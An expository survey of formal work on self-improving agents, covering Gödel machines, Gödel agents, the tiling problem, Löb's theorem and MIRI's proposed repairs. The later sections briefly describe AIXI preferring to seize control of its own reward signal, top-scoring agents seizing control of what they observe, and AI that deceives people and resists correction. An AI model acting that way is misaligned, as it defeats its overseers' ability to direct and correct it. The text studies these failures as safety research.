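Schmidhuber and his colleague Bas Steunebrink tried to build a Gödel machine. *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), an interview about the project, describes Sleight, a system Steunebrink wrote to support it. A program running in Sleight can read and change its own code and memory. Sleight divides computation into tiny blocks and can pause between any two of them, so a program has about 50 million chances per second to inspect itself. A program can easily disable itself by changing its code or memory, but it cannot crash Sleight.

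Steunebrink considered the problem of self-inspection solved, but the proofs were unfinished. He was still encoding a description of how the system works in a form that the system itself could use, and he named Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, as a possible obstacle. He was also curious how well existing theorem-proving programs would work, because they are normally built on the assumption that the facts stay the same during a proof. That assumption is false for a Gödel machine even if its environment is static, because the memory it reasons about changes as it reasons.

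The ideal design gave Steunebrink a clear list of parts to build and led him to a precise question about how a program can examine itself while running, but it gave him no way to make the proofs computationally feasible. He told Muehlhauser that he doubted anyone would succeed by starting an "ultimate algorithm" and waiting. He was also working on systems that people would test and correct as they grew.

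### Gödel agents with a few states

In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework* (2015), Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers started from a smaller model, representing both the agent and the environment as Moore machines. A Moore machine has a fixed number of internal states, an output for each state, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. They chose it over the Turing machine, the standard model of a computer with unlimited memory, because it simplifies proofs and experiments and its number of states is a natural measure of complexity. Their working hypothesis was that many features of self-improvement already appear at this scale.

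They also dropped Hutter's turn-based time, in which an agent cannot tell whether its last percept took a second or a billion years to arrive. Moore machines all move at every tick, so an agent that needs ten ticks to work something out has to output something during each of them. An agent can therefore improve by finding the same action sooner, which would make no difference in Hutter's model.

An agent's loss in an environment is the gap between its score and the best score any agent in the group achieves there. A Gödel agent is one whose worst loss across the environments is the smallest in the group. The scores in this example are invented.

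| Agent | Score in environment 1 | Score in environment 2 | Losses | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0 and 7 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 6 and 0 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 3 and 3 | 3 |

C is the Gödel agent, although it is not the best in either environment. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that a finite group of agents always contains at least one Gödel agent, even with infinitely many environments, as long as the scores have upper and lower limits. If there are infinitely many agents as well, there may be no Gödel agent, but some agents come arbitrarily close to the lower limit on worst loss.

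Hutter's heaven and hell example is also a problem for this definition. Every Moore agent must commit to a first action, and so loses everything in one of the two environments. All agents therefore have the same worst-case loss, which makes them all Gödel agents. The definition is useful only if the set of environments excludes such traps.

Zimmermann and colleagues also wanted to avoid choosing the length of the agent's life, which Hutter had called the only significant arbitrary choice in AIXI. They suggested scoring some agents by the probability that they avoid disaster forever. In their insurance example, a company starts with capital of 1 and earns premiums of 0.2 per unit of time. Claims average 0.2 and arrive once every two units. The company has a 96% chance of never going bankrupt, and this probability serves as a definite score without a final date.

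A simulation tested how an agent's size affects its worst loss, using 500 random environments of five states each and 100,000 random agents for each number of states from two to eight. The smallest worst loss fell as the agents gained states, but by less each time. This is weak evidence, because random environments contain little for an agent to learn. The sample also covered a much smaller share of the possible agents as their size grew. With the four actions and six percepts used, there are 65,536 different two-state agents but more than 10⁴⁸ eight-state agents, far too many to check even in this tiny model. The levelling off could therefore partly reflect good agents that the sample missed.

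The Gödel agent shares little with the Gödel machine except its name and aim. It has no proof searcher and never changes its table of states, and Zimmermann and colleagues did not establish exactly how the two are related. Its definition is closer to Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but it uses a worst case instead of an average.

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) presents a later toy case that includes rewriting again. It models a finite set of programs that generate other programs at random, with fixed probabilities. The system replaces its current program whenever that program generates one with a better score, meaning fewer expected steps to the best program. In Wang's four-program example, one program generates each of the four with equal probability. Starting from that program, the system would take four steps on average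 to reach the best program without switching, but 2⅔ if it switches to the second-best program when that comes up first.

In simulations with up to about a million programs, the number of steps grew logarithmically with the number of programs, and all 100 runs of one large test reached the best program. This speed depended on scores that Wang had calculated beforehand, and calculating them took longer than checking every program in the set. As in the Gödel machine, recognising improvements took most of the computation.

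## The tiling problem in a fully known world, 2011 to 2013

A Gödel machine may never find a proof that a rewrite is worthwhile, because the search takes too long. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff removed that difficulty by giving their agent unlimited time to search. They found that, in the most natural design, the proof the agent needs does not exist.

In a 2011 talk, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, asked how an agent could replace itself with a better one that accepts just as much mathematics, given the logician Martin Löb's 1955 theorem. He and Marcello Herreshoff refined their model at MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013, with help from Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano. They called this the tiling problem, after tiles that repeat across a floor. A property tiles when an agent that has it is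 not motivated to build successors that lack it.

### The world and the rule for acting

In the basic model, the agent lives in a closed, deterministic world, like the world of two registers, and knows all its rules. Each action has exactly one result. Later versions add sensors and probabilities.

The agent reasons in a formal theory, T, which is a set of axioms with rules for drawing conclusions from them. T contains Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA is enough for reasoning about programs and proofs, because both are strings of symbols, which can be encoded as numbers.

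The agent takes an action b only if T proves b → OK. The arrow means "if … then", and OK means that the agent's choice either achieves the goal or leaves things undisturbed. If the agent finds no such proof for any action, it does nothing. It does not rank actions, so it may take any action that has a proof. This rule is very cautious, but it suits the register world, where the harm from a wrong setting far exceeds the benefit of a right one.

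Building a successor is an action like any other, so it also needs a proof. Suppose the successor uses the same theory and follows the same rule. The parent can read the successor's code and would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action b only if T proves b → OK. The code guarantees this.
2. If T proves b → OK, then b → OK is true.
3. Any action the successor takes will therefore be OK.
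4. If the successor takes no action, it leaves things undisturbed, which is also OK.
5. Building the successor is therefore OK.

Only step 2 causes trouble. The parent knows only that the successor will have found some proof, and it has to get from "T proves this" to "this is true" without seeing that proof. The parent also relies on T's proofs when it acts itself, but then it has the statement as the last line of a proof it has found. Logicians call a theory sound if everything it proves is true. Step 2 is a claim about the soundness of T, and the parent has to prove it using T alone.

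### Löb's theorem

Let □P stand for "T proves P". Step 2 then has the form □P → P, where P is the statement b → OK. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

In other words, if T can prove that its own proofs of P are reliable, then it can already prove P. The argument needs three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions.

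| Fact | Name | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| If T proves P, then T proves □P | Rule of necessitation | A proof is finite, and T can verify it line by line |
| T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q) | Axiom K | Putting a proof of P → Q together with a proof of P gives a proof of Q |
| T proves □P → □□P | Axiom 4 | T can itself carry out the reasoning behind the rule of necessitation |

It also needs a self-referential sentence. For any sentence P, Gödel's method of encoding sentences as numbers gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P. Informally, L means "if this sentence is provable, then P".

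Now assume that T proves □P → P. T can then prove each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → P), from the definition of L.
2. □L → □(□L → P), from line 1 by necessitation and axiom K.
3. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 2 by axiom K.
4. □L → □□L, which is axiom 4.
5. □L → □P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → P, from line 5 and the assumption.
7. L, because line 6 is equivalent to L.
8. □L, from line 7 by necessitation.
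9. P, from lines 6 and 8.

If P is the false statement 0 = 1, then □P → P means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T could prove this, it would also prove 0 = 1. This gives Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

The theorem means that T can prove step 2 for an action b only if T already proves b → OK. Since step 2 has to cover every action the successor could take, the parent would need a separate proof for each one. In the register world, 254 of the 256 settings are disastrous. For a disastrous setting, the parent could prove "if the successor writes this setting, the result is OK" only by proving that the successor will not write it, so it would have to predict the successor's choice. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this barrier the Löbian obstacle.

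### Assistants, notebooks and long proofs

The same barrier affects much simpler kinds of trust. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) imagined a machine that is allowed to perform some action once it has proved a statement A. It builds an assistant that uses the same axioms, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can't act on the report until it has obtained the proof and checked every line, even though it already knows that the check will succeed.

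The machine cannot rely on its own proofs either. It may find a short proof that a proof of A exists, but it cannot conclude A from this, and the proof of A itself may be astronomically long. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of problems left open after a later MIRI workshop, describes an agent that proves a hard theorem, writes it in a notebook and reads the entry a week later. The agent knows that it must have proved the theorem, but cannot conclude that the theorem is true.

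Weaver pointed out that an easy change to the rule for acting handles these cases. A proof of □A is allowed to permit whatever a proof of A permits, so the machine only has to act as if it believed that □A implies A. This change is not enough if the machine can prove "A or □A" but neither half, or if it can prove that, for every number n, T proves A(n), but cannot prove the single statement that A(n) holds for every n.

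Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether some theory T could always go from proving "T proves A(n) for every n" to proving "A(n) holds for every n". Weaver proved that no consistent theory with computable axioms and enough arithmetic can. Let A(n) be "n does not encode a proof in T of 0 = 1". T can prove that it proves A(n) for every n, by considering two cases. If n encodes no such proof, a finite check confirms this. If n does encode one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). If T could then conclude that A(n) holds for every n, it would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

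To cover all four cases, Weaver added a symbol, □, for "assertible". A statement is assertible if it has a perfect justification, which is broader than having a proof in a fixed formal theory. His extended theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible, and his agents treat an assertible statement as good enough to act on. The theory avoids a contradiction partly by giving up the rule that every statement about assertibility is either true or false, and by not assuming that assertible statements are true.

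Successors that act for themselves are harder to approve, because the parent has to approve not just one reported theorem but every judgement the successor might make. Weaver suggested forbidding the successor to act and using it only as a theorem-proving assistant. That makes the problem solvable, but the assistant is no longer a successor in the full sense.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* finds the obstacle outside arithmetic too. Standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model rational agents, contain the same rules and become inconsistent when the agent can also form self-referential sentences. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this and still give a recognisable account of human knowledge and belief.

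### Why the axioms get weaker

A theory cannot prove its own soundness, but a stronger theory can. Let T₀ be PA together with the facts about the world. T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom that T₀ is sound, T₂ is T₁ plus the axiom that T₁ is sound, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten replacements the agent uses T₀, and the list has no weaker theory for its successor to use.

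Starting from an infinite level does not keep the chain from ending. An agent could use a theory, Tω, that includes the soundness of every Tₙ with finite n, but its successor has to use one particular Tₙ. If n is a million, the chain ends after a million further replacements. Starting from a larger infinite ordinal does not help either, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

A finite chain might still be long enough in practice. A designer could start at level 10¹⁰⁰, and the chain would outlast any real machine. But it still wouldn't tile, because each successor lacks an axiom that its parent had and is therefore mathematically weaker.

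The hydra game is a standard example of such a loss. A player cuts heads off a branching monster, and more heads grow back after each cut. Every strategy eventually kills every hydra. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. PA plus the axiom that PA is sound can prove it for all heights, because it can prove that PA has a proof for each height, and the axiom implies that these proofs are correct. If an agent that uses this stronger theory builds a successor that uses only PA, the successor can't prove the result for all heights, although its parent could.

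### Simulation and the Vingean principle

A parent could avoid the obstacle by running its successor's code in advance to predict exactly what it will do. Once a parent in the small register world knows that its successor will write 2 and 6, it can prove "if the successor does b, the result is OK" for all 256 settings. For 2 and 6 the result is OK, and for the other settings the "if" part is false. Löb's theorem doesn't block this proof, because the parent never relies on the successor's proofs.

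Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded this solution as worthless. A parent that works out every choice its successor will make has already done all the successor's thinking, so it gains nothing by delegating. The method also fails if the successor can work out things the parent cannot, and that ability is the main reason to build a successor. Simulation works in the toy case only because the parent has unlimited computing power, a simplification that here makes the problem look easier than it is.

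They therefore required that a parent be able to approve a successor without predicting its exact actions. This requirement is called the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that writers cannot foresee exactly what a character smarter than themselves would do. In the formal model, the parent may prove statements that cover every action the successor might take, such as "it acts only on a valid proof", but may not work out which action the successor will take. The five-step argument above meets this requirement.

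*Vingean Reflection* contrasts such an agent with one that works backwards from every possible ending, as Shannon's perfect chess player does. That player works out what to do in every situation before its first move, so it never has to trust its later choices. An agent with limited computation has to leave some decisions for later, so it needs a reason to expect that it will make them well.

Under this requirement, the agent still has unlimited computing power but may not use it to run the simulation that would make the problem trivial. Whatever it can still prove is then more likely to hold for an agent that could not run the simulation.

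### A program that is offered chocolate

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer cousin_it, reduces the problem to a program that answers two kinds of question: whether it would like some chocolate, and whether, given the source code of a program Y, it accepts Y as its successor. A program is a winner if it takes the chocolate, every successor it accepts takes the chocolate, every successor they accept does too, and so on forever. Any other program is a loser. To keep time limits out of the problem, programs can look up whether PA proves a given statement.

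All the programs in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* take the chocolate and differ only in which successors they accept. The names below are only labels.

| Program | Accepts Y if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuser | Never | Wins, but has no successors |
| Copier | Y has exactly the same code | Wins, but rejects even harmless changes |
| Prover | PA proves that Y is a winner | Wins, but rejects itself |
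| Conditional prover | PA proves "if this program is a winner, so is Y" | Loses, because it accepts everything |
| Step counter | PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than this program | Wins and accepts itself |
| Subset checker | PA proves that Y takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that this program accepts | Wins and accepts itself |

Prover resembles the agent in the original model. For Prover to accept itself, PA would have to prove that Prover is a winner, and therefore that every program Y it accepts is a winner. PA would then have to prove "if PA proves that Y is a winner, then Y is a winner" for every program Y. If Y is a program that turns down the chocolate, PA can prove that Y is not a winner, so it would follow in PA that PA never proves Y is a winner. That amounts to PA proving its own consistency, which it cannot do.

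Conditional prover assumes its own success, which seems to avoid the problem but makes it accept every program, including those that refuse chocolate. It accepts a program Y if PA proves the statement Q, "if Conditional prover is a winner, then Y is a winner". If PA proves Q, then Conditional prover accepts Y. If Conditional prover is also a winner, everything it accepts is a winner, including Y. So if PA proves Q, then Q is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA proves Q. The argument works for any Y.

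Step counter measures how soon a chain of programs could lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses the chocolate, and in two steps if it accepts a successor that refuses it. Step counter accepts Y only if PA proves, for every n, that if Step counter cannot lose within n steps, then neither can Y.

Step counter takes the chocolate, so it cannot lose in one step. If PA is sound, no successor it accepts can lose in one step either, so Step counter cannot lose in two steps. Its successors then cannot lose in two steps, so it cannot lose in three, and so on. It accepts itself because "Step counter cannot lose sooner than Step counter" is trivially true. It also accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner.

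The trick that defeated Conditional prover does not work here, because each handover uses up a step. PA can prove that if Step counter accepts Y and is safe for n + 1 steps, then Y is safe for n steps. Löb's theorem would apply only if PA could reach the same conclusion from Step counter being safe for just n steps.

A correspondent named Wei suggested Subset checker. Step counter accepts at least one program that Subset checker rejects, so even in this tiny world there may be no single obvious rule for which successors an agent should accept.

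*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) changes Prover differently, by redefining a good program. A good program takes the chocolate, and PA proves that each successor it accepts is good in the same sense. The new Prover accepts Y if PA proves that Y is good. To accept itself, Prover needs PA to prove only "if PA proves that Y is good, then PA proves that Y is good". Every statement implies itself, so PA can prove this and Prover accepts itself.

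If PA is sound, an observer can conclude that the whole chain takes the chocolate, but the program can prove only that each future successor will come with a proof. The program also rejects a reasonable variant that accepts a successor after proving that a proof of the successor's goodness exists. Payor calls the method brittle because it works only when the successor searches for proofs in nearly the same way as its parent.

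### Endless descent

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two technical repairs for the original model. One, which *Vingean Reflection* calls "Marcello's Waterfall" after Herreshoff, replaces the finite list of theories with an endless one. T₀ has an axiom that T₁ is sound, T₁ has an axiom that T₂ is sound, and so on. From here on, these labels refer to the new list, and a higher number means a later successor.

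Such a definition is circular because each theory is defined in terms of the next. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* (Stiennon, 2013) reports a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits the definition.

The simplest version of this sequence is inconsistent, again because of Löb's theorem. Let P be "every theory in the sequence is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves P. Every Tₙ contains PA, so it also proves P, which implies that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. But Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, and therefore consistent. Each Tₙ is therefore inconsistent, so P is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves P, then P". By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, and every theory in the sequence is inconsistent.

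To prevent this, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff put a condition in front of each axiom. It concerns Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual foundation for mathematics, which is much stronger than PA. The axiom of Tₙ becomes:

If the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.

If ZF is consistent, a mechanical check can confirm, for any particular n, that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Tₙ can prove the result of this check and so prove that Tₙ₊₁ is sound. But PA can't prove that the check succeeds for every n, because that would prove the consistency of ZF. PA therefore can't prove that every theory in the sequence proves the next one sound, so the argument that ruled out the simple version does not apply.

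The repaired sequence is consistent if ZF is. To see why, suppose first that ZF contains a contradiction and n encodes the earliest proof of one. The condition in Tₙ is then false, so Tₙ adds nothing to PA. Tₙ₋₁ adds only the soundness of PA, and finitely many such steps lead back to T₀, which ZF can still prove consistent.

ZF therefore proves that if ZF is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent, or equivalently, that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZF could prove that T₀ is inconsistent, and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories are then also consistent, because a contradiction in any of them would produce one in the theory before it.

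### A false belief about set theory

Every theory in the repaired sequence also proves that ZF is inconsistent, which almost all mathematicians think is false. The proof uses Löb's theorem again. Let C be "ZF is inconsistent" and let Q be "every Tₙ proves C". Suppose PA proves Q. Then each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves C. If n does not encode a contradiction in ZF, Tₙ can infer C from the fact that Tₙ₊₁ proves it. If n does encode one, Tₙ can prove C by checking that contradiction. Either way Tₙ proves C, so Q follows from the assumption that PA proves it. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Q.

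The agent can check any number and find no contradiction there, yet it has a proof that a contradiction exists somewhere. This proof can affect what it does. Suppose its goal is that the registers eventually hold 2 and 6, with no deadline. It can start a program that searches for a contradiction in ZF and sets the registers to those values when it finds one. T₀ proves that the search will end, so the agent may choose this action. But if ZF is consistent, the search never ends and the program never sets the registers.

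*Vingean Reflection* describes a more general form of this failure, the procrastination paradox. An agent that trusts its later self to achieve the goal can put off the work, and so can the later self. In jessicata's version, an endless chain of agents proves that one of them will press a button, but none ever does. She thought this could probably be avoided if the agent's utility function gave less weight to later success, because waiting forever would then lower its utility. The basic model has no such utility function.

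Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit a sequence built in essentially the same way to the logician Albert Visser. They also cite a theorem by Walsh and Fedor Pakhomov, which implies that no better condition can remove the false belief while keeping everything else. A theory is 2-consistent if it is consistent with every true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where a finite calculation can check the rest. Under this theorem, no computer program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each one proves that the next is 2-consistent.

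A true theory is 2-consistent, and a theory that proves its successor fully sound also proves that successor 2-consistent. An endless, computable chain of full trust, in which each theory proves the next fully sound, must therefore contain at least one theory that proves something false. For weaker forms of trust, there are chains in which no theory proves anything false.

Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gave one such chain, based on work with Christiano. Each theory keeps the condition about ZF but proves only that the next theory is consistent, not that all the next theory's theorems are true. The theories are all sound if ZF is consistent.

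The weaker claim is enough for statements that some checkable event never happens. If the event did happen, PA could prove that it had. A successor that had proved "this never happens" would then be inconsistent, but the parent can prove that it is consistent. Agents using this chain can therefore tile when their goal has this form, such as never destroying the world, provided a computer could calculate the world's state at each moment. Setting the registers by a fixed deadline also qualifies, because checking it takes a finite calculation, but setting them eventually, with no deadline, does not.

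Each theory in Fallenstein's chain is still slightly weaker than the one before, but after some point all of them have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of mathematical strength. *Vingean Reflection* lists this version as one that avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. However, the agent still has to change its theory at every step.

### Safety for κ steps

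The other repair in the 2013 paper, parametric polymorphism, lets parent and successor use exactly the same theory. Fallenstein had developed the idea. It adds to T a symbol κ (the Greek letter kappa) that stands for some whole number, but the axioms do not fix which one. The theory then trusts its own proofs with a small deduction:

If κ is greater than 0 and T proves a statement about κ, then the same statement is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

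The agent acts only on a proof that its action is safe for the next κ steps. If κ is 3, a parent acting at time 0 needs a proof of safety up to time 3. Its successor, acting at time 1, will have a proof of safety up to time 4. The parent has to deduct one step from anything the successor proves, which still leaves the safety up to time 3 that it needs. The same calculation works for every positive κ, and if κ is 0 there are no steps to protect. The parent can therefore approve a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms.

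The theory avoids Löb's theorem by leaving open whether κ is positive. If P does not mention κ, subtracting 1 from κ does not change P, and the axiom becomes "if κ is greater than 0, then □P → P". If T could prove that κ is positive, it would prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent.

If T's original axioms are true, induction on κ shows that T is consistent. When κ is 0, the new axiom requires nothing. If all the axioms are true when κ is n, then everything T proves is true for that value. So when κ is n + 1, everything T proves is true once κ is replaced with κ − 1, as the new axiom requires. The axioms can therefore be true for any value of κ. Someone reasoning from outside the system can conclude that the agent's actions are safe for any finite number of steps.

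The agent itself cannot draw this conclusion. It has a proof of safety for κ steps, but it cannot tell whether κ is a trillion or zero, and κ doesn't correspond to anything in its world. It is hard to say what it would mean for a rational agent to believe such a theory. The method also requires that the goal can be divided into steps, and that "safe for the next κ steps" is a sensible substitute for what the designer wants.

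*Vingean Reflection* identifies a further limit, which is that the agent trusts copies of itself about later decisions but not about the one it faces now. Suppose the agent faces a hard choice and sees an exact copy in the same situation think it through and choose an action. Imitating the copy would save time, but the agent would lose a step of safety by relying on the copy's proof, and no time has passed to make up for the loss.

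One reader objected that perhaps agents should not imitate in this way. If a perfect predictor told an agent that it was about to take some action, the agent could reason that the action must be safe because it takes only safe actions. It could then take the action, whatever it was, without anyone having checked it. *Vingean Reflection* therefore specifies that the copy must have made its decision independently.

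The κ method does better than the waterfall when an agent examines its own code. A strict agent that cannot prove its later self will be safe may prefer to destroy itself. An agent using the waterfall can avoid this only by rewriting itself to use the next theory in the sequence each time it examines its code, while an agent using κ can leave its code unchanged.

Weaver called the two repairs clever but thought they had "a nonstandard flavor", which he considered probably unavoidable unless someone fundamentally changed the problem. His own solution for successors that act has the same flavour. It uses an endless list of unspecified numbers, κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., each larger than the next by 1. Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease forever, but they can fit any finite part of the list, and a proof can use only a finite part. The first agent needs to prove the goal "assertible" κ₁ times over,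 its successor κ₂ times over, and so on.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered their repairs only a partial answer. The repairs show that Löb's theorem does not rule out an endless chain of successors that lose no strength, but neither provides a theory that a designer would want an agent to use. More recent work often requires less than proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the Löbian obstacle as a formal limit on self-improvement, but requires only that a system approximately trust its successor over a fixed number of steps.

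## The reasons given for starting with toy cases, and the objections

When Yudkowsky and Herreshoff released a draft of their tiling paper in 2013, Yudkowsky conceded that it was very far from how a realistic AI would work, and that first-order logic describes few real environments well apart from the inside of a computer chip. He also said he could not be certain that the tiling problem would be relevant to realistic agents in the way Shannon's ideal program was relevant to real chess. He and others have still given several reasons for starting with such cases, some of which have held up better than others.

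### When unlimited computation is not enough

Yudkowsky's main reason is that people do not yet understand a problem if they cannot describe a program that would solve it on an unlimited computer. Poe was in this position with chess, because he lacked the idea of searching through moves and replies. Soares and Fallenstein make the same comparison in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), MIRI's research plan at the time. A programmer who had never thought of a tree of moves could hardly explain why a rule of thumb such as counting pieces should work.

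The argument is correct that if no program can solve a problem with unlimited computation, none can with less, because a program that works on a small computer also works on a bigger one. But the argument is about what people understand, and people can build things they do not understand. Nobody had written down an ideal solution to conversation before engineers trained language models to converse. Soares and Fallenstein accept that application has often come before theory, but they claim that certain theoretical insights have to come first when mistakes could cost lives. The argument therefore gives a stronger reason to distrust a working system than to predict that nobody will build one.

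Soares and Fallenstein conclude that testing alone cannot justify confidence in a capable system. Their example is a search program that Bird and Layzell described in 2002. The program was meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead, it turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. The example is also a warning about toy cases. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the program would not have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. A proof about the simulated board would not have covered the radio either.

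The argument covers unlimited computing power but not unrealistic settings. Failing to solve a problem in an unrealistic setting suggests confusion about the realistic problem only if the realistic problem is at least as hard. The tiling problem may not meet this condition, because its agent has to prove that a successor is safe, while a real agent might need only very good evidence.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, raised a similar objection in a 2013 exchange with Fallenstein. He argued that human reasoning does not seem to run into Löb's theorem, and that engineers verify complicated programs every day even though Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all of them. An agent can choose successors that are easy to verify. It could, for example, sort all the states of the world into a finite number of groups and draw an arrow from one group to another wherever any state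 in the first could lead to any state in the second. Because this may add paths that the actual states don't allow but never misses a real one, the successor is safe if no path leads to a disastrous group.

Fallenstein replied that this works only while the parent understands how the successor operates. The parent may understand the next program, but it will not understand the millionth, which a much more capable program will design on principles the parent does not know. The parent therefore needs a general reason to expect that good successors will build good successors, and Löb's theorem blocks the most natural one. Steinhardt and Fallenstein disagreed about whether a real agent would ever need an argument of that form, not about the theorem itself.

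### Small risks and many rewrites

Yudkowsky's case for studying proof, even though it is far from practice, depends on how many times an agent rewrites itself. If each rewrite has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through n rewrites safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives the total chance of catastrophe for some invented values.

| Risk per rewrite | 100 rewrites | 1 million rewrites | 1 billion rewrites |
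|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.0000001% | 0.001% | 1% |

Testing cannot establish a risk as low as the one in the last row. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100 billion, a tester would need about 300 billion independent trials without a single failure. A proof, by contrast, is as reliable as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, the risk does not build up from one rewrite to the next. Yudkowsky denied that he was seeking a feeling of absolute safety, and he proposed something like proof only for certain kinds of rewrite at certain stages of an agent's development.

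The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on p staying constant. If successors get better at avoiding mistakes, the total risk could stay limited even over an endless chain. For example, if the first rewrite has a risk of 0.1%, the second a quarter of the first, the third a ninth of the first, and so on, the total never reaches 0.17%. Some bad rewrites are also reversible, so they are not catastrophes if somebody notices in time.

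The number of rewrites matters just as much. Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine an exact computer copy of his own brain trying to reach superhuman intelligence through billions of small changes, using only careful human reasoning to check them. Fallenstein expected that the copy would either end up broken or with different values, or give up on most of the changes because it lacked confidence in them. An agent that changes itself a hundred times under human supervision is in the first column of the table, where its designers can learn much more from tests.

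### Exact models and what they assume

Another advantage of a formal model is that anyone can check what follows from it, so its author cannot deny the consequences. The standard example is AIXI, which Hutter defined with a published formula. If AIXI learns that some course of action would give it control of its own reward signal, and so the highest possible reward from then on, it will prefer that to doing the task the rewards were supposed to encourage. If Hutter had described AIXI only informally, he could have answered that a sensible agent would never behave like that. Soares and Fallenstein raise the same problem for Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, on which the agents with the best scores are likely to be those that seize control of what they observe.

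Writing a goal down exactly can also reveal that part of it is missing. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent whose goal is to produce as much diamond as possible, with diamond seemingly easy to define as carbon atoms in a particular arrangement. Somebody still has to specify how to find atoms in the agent's model of the world, because the model is a computer program in which nothing has to be labeled "atom". This gets harder if the designers described the goal in terms of an older theory and the agent then discovers that the world follows quantum physics.

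However, an exact result shows only what is true in the model. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright made this objection to economic theory in *The Vanity of Rigour in Economics* (1999). Galileo rolled balls down smooth slopes to remove friction and study the effect of gravity by itself. Cartwright accepts unrealistic assumptions that isolate a cause in this way. But economists have few general principles to reason from, so they add assumptions about the structure of an imaginary economy just to be able to deduce a result. The result may then depend on that structure, and a rigorous deduction gives no reason to expect the same result in a real economy.

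The tiling problem contains both kinds of assumption. The closed, deterministic world is like Galileo's slope, because it excludes noise and faulty sensors. The assumption that the agent acts only on what a fixed formal theory proves is part of the problem's structure. Löb's theorem still causes trouble in a noisy world, but it doesn't apply without the formal theory. Soares and Fallenstein defend the formal-theory assumption as a starting point. Engineers already use formal logic where they need extreme reliability, as in autopilot software, and an agent might do the same before a dangerous change to itself, even if most of its reasoning were less strict.

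### Whether capable agents come closer to the ideal

Early chess programs often made strange moves that reflected the quirks of their algorithms. To a human observer, a strong modern program just seems to play good chess. Perhaps agents in general become less quirky as they become more capable. An exact ideal would then describe a very capable agent better than a weak one, and results about ideal agents would become more relevant as AI improves.

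In chess, this convergence is in the moves that programs make. Two programs can make the same moves for quite different internal reasons, and a theorem about how an agent judges its own proofs concerns those reasons. Convergence may also be uneven. For example, time pressure would not affect an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, but it hurt the models that Tang and colleagues tested.

A more practical reason for working on paper was that no program in 2013 could reason about changing itself in any natural way. A programmer could have built a small demonstration, but only by rigging it to produce that behaviour.

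This reason is now much weaker. The agents that Ren and colleagues survey rewrite their own instructions, tools and code. A researcher can now show such an agent two possible successors, record which it chooses, and test whether the choice changes when one successor has a different goal.

Such experiments would not settle the tiling problem. Today's agents usually keep a change because it did well in tests, so they never reach the step that Löb's theorem blocks. They also cannot yet produce a chain of a million successors. A theorist who still gives this reason for working on paper instead of running experiments needs to name a behaviour that today's agents cannot show.

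### Simple cases as counterexamples

Paul Christiano, who had helped refine the tiling paper, gave a different reason in 2021. He was looking for a way to train AI that avoids what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He wanted the method to work whatever neural networks turned out to be like. Such a method has to work in simple and extreme cases too, so one plausible simple case where it fails is enough to reject it. In his research, he alternated between proposing a method and looking for a story where it fails.

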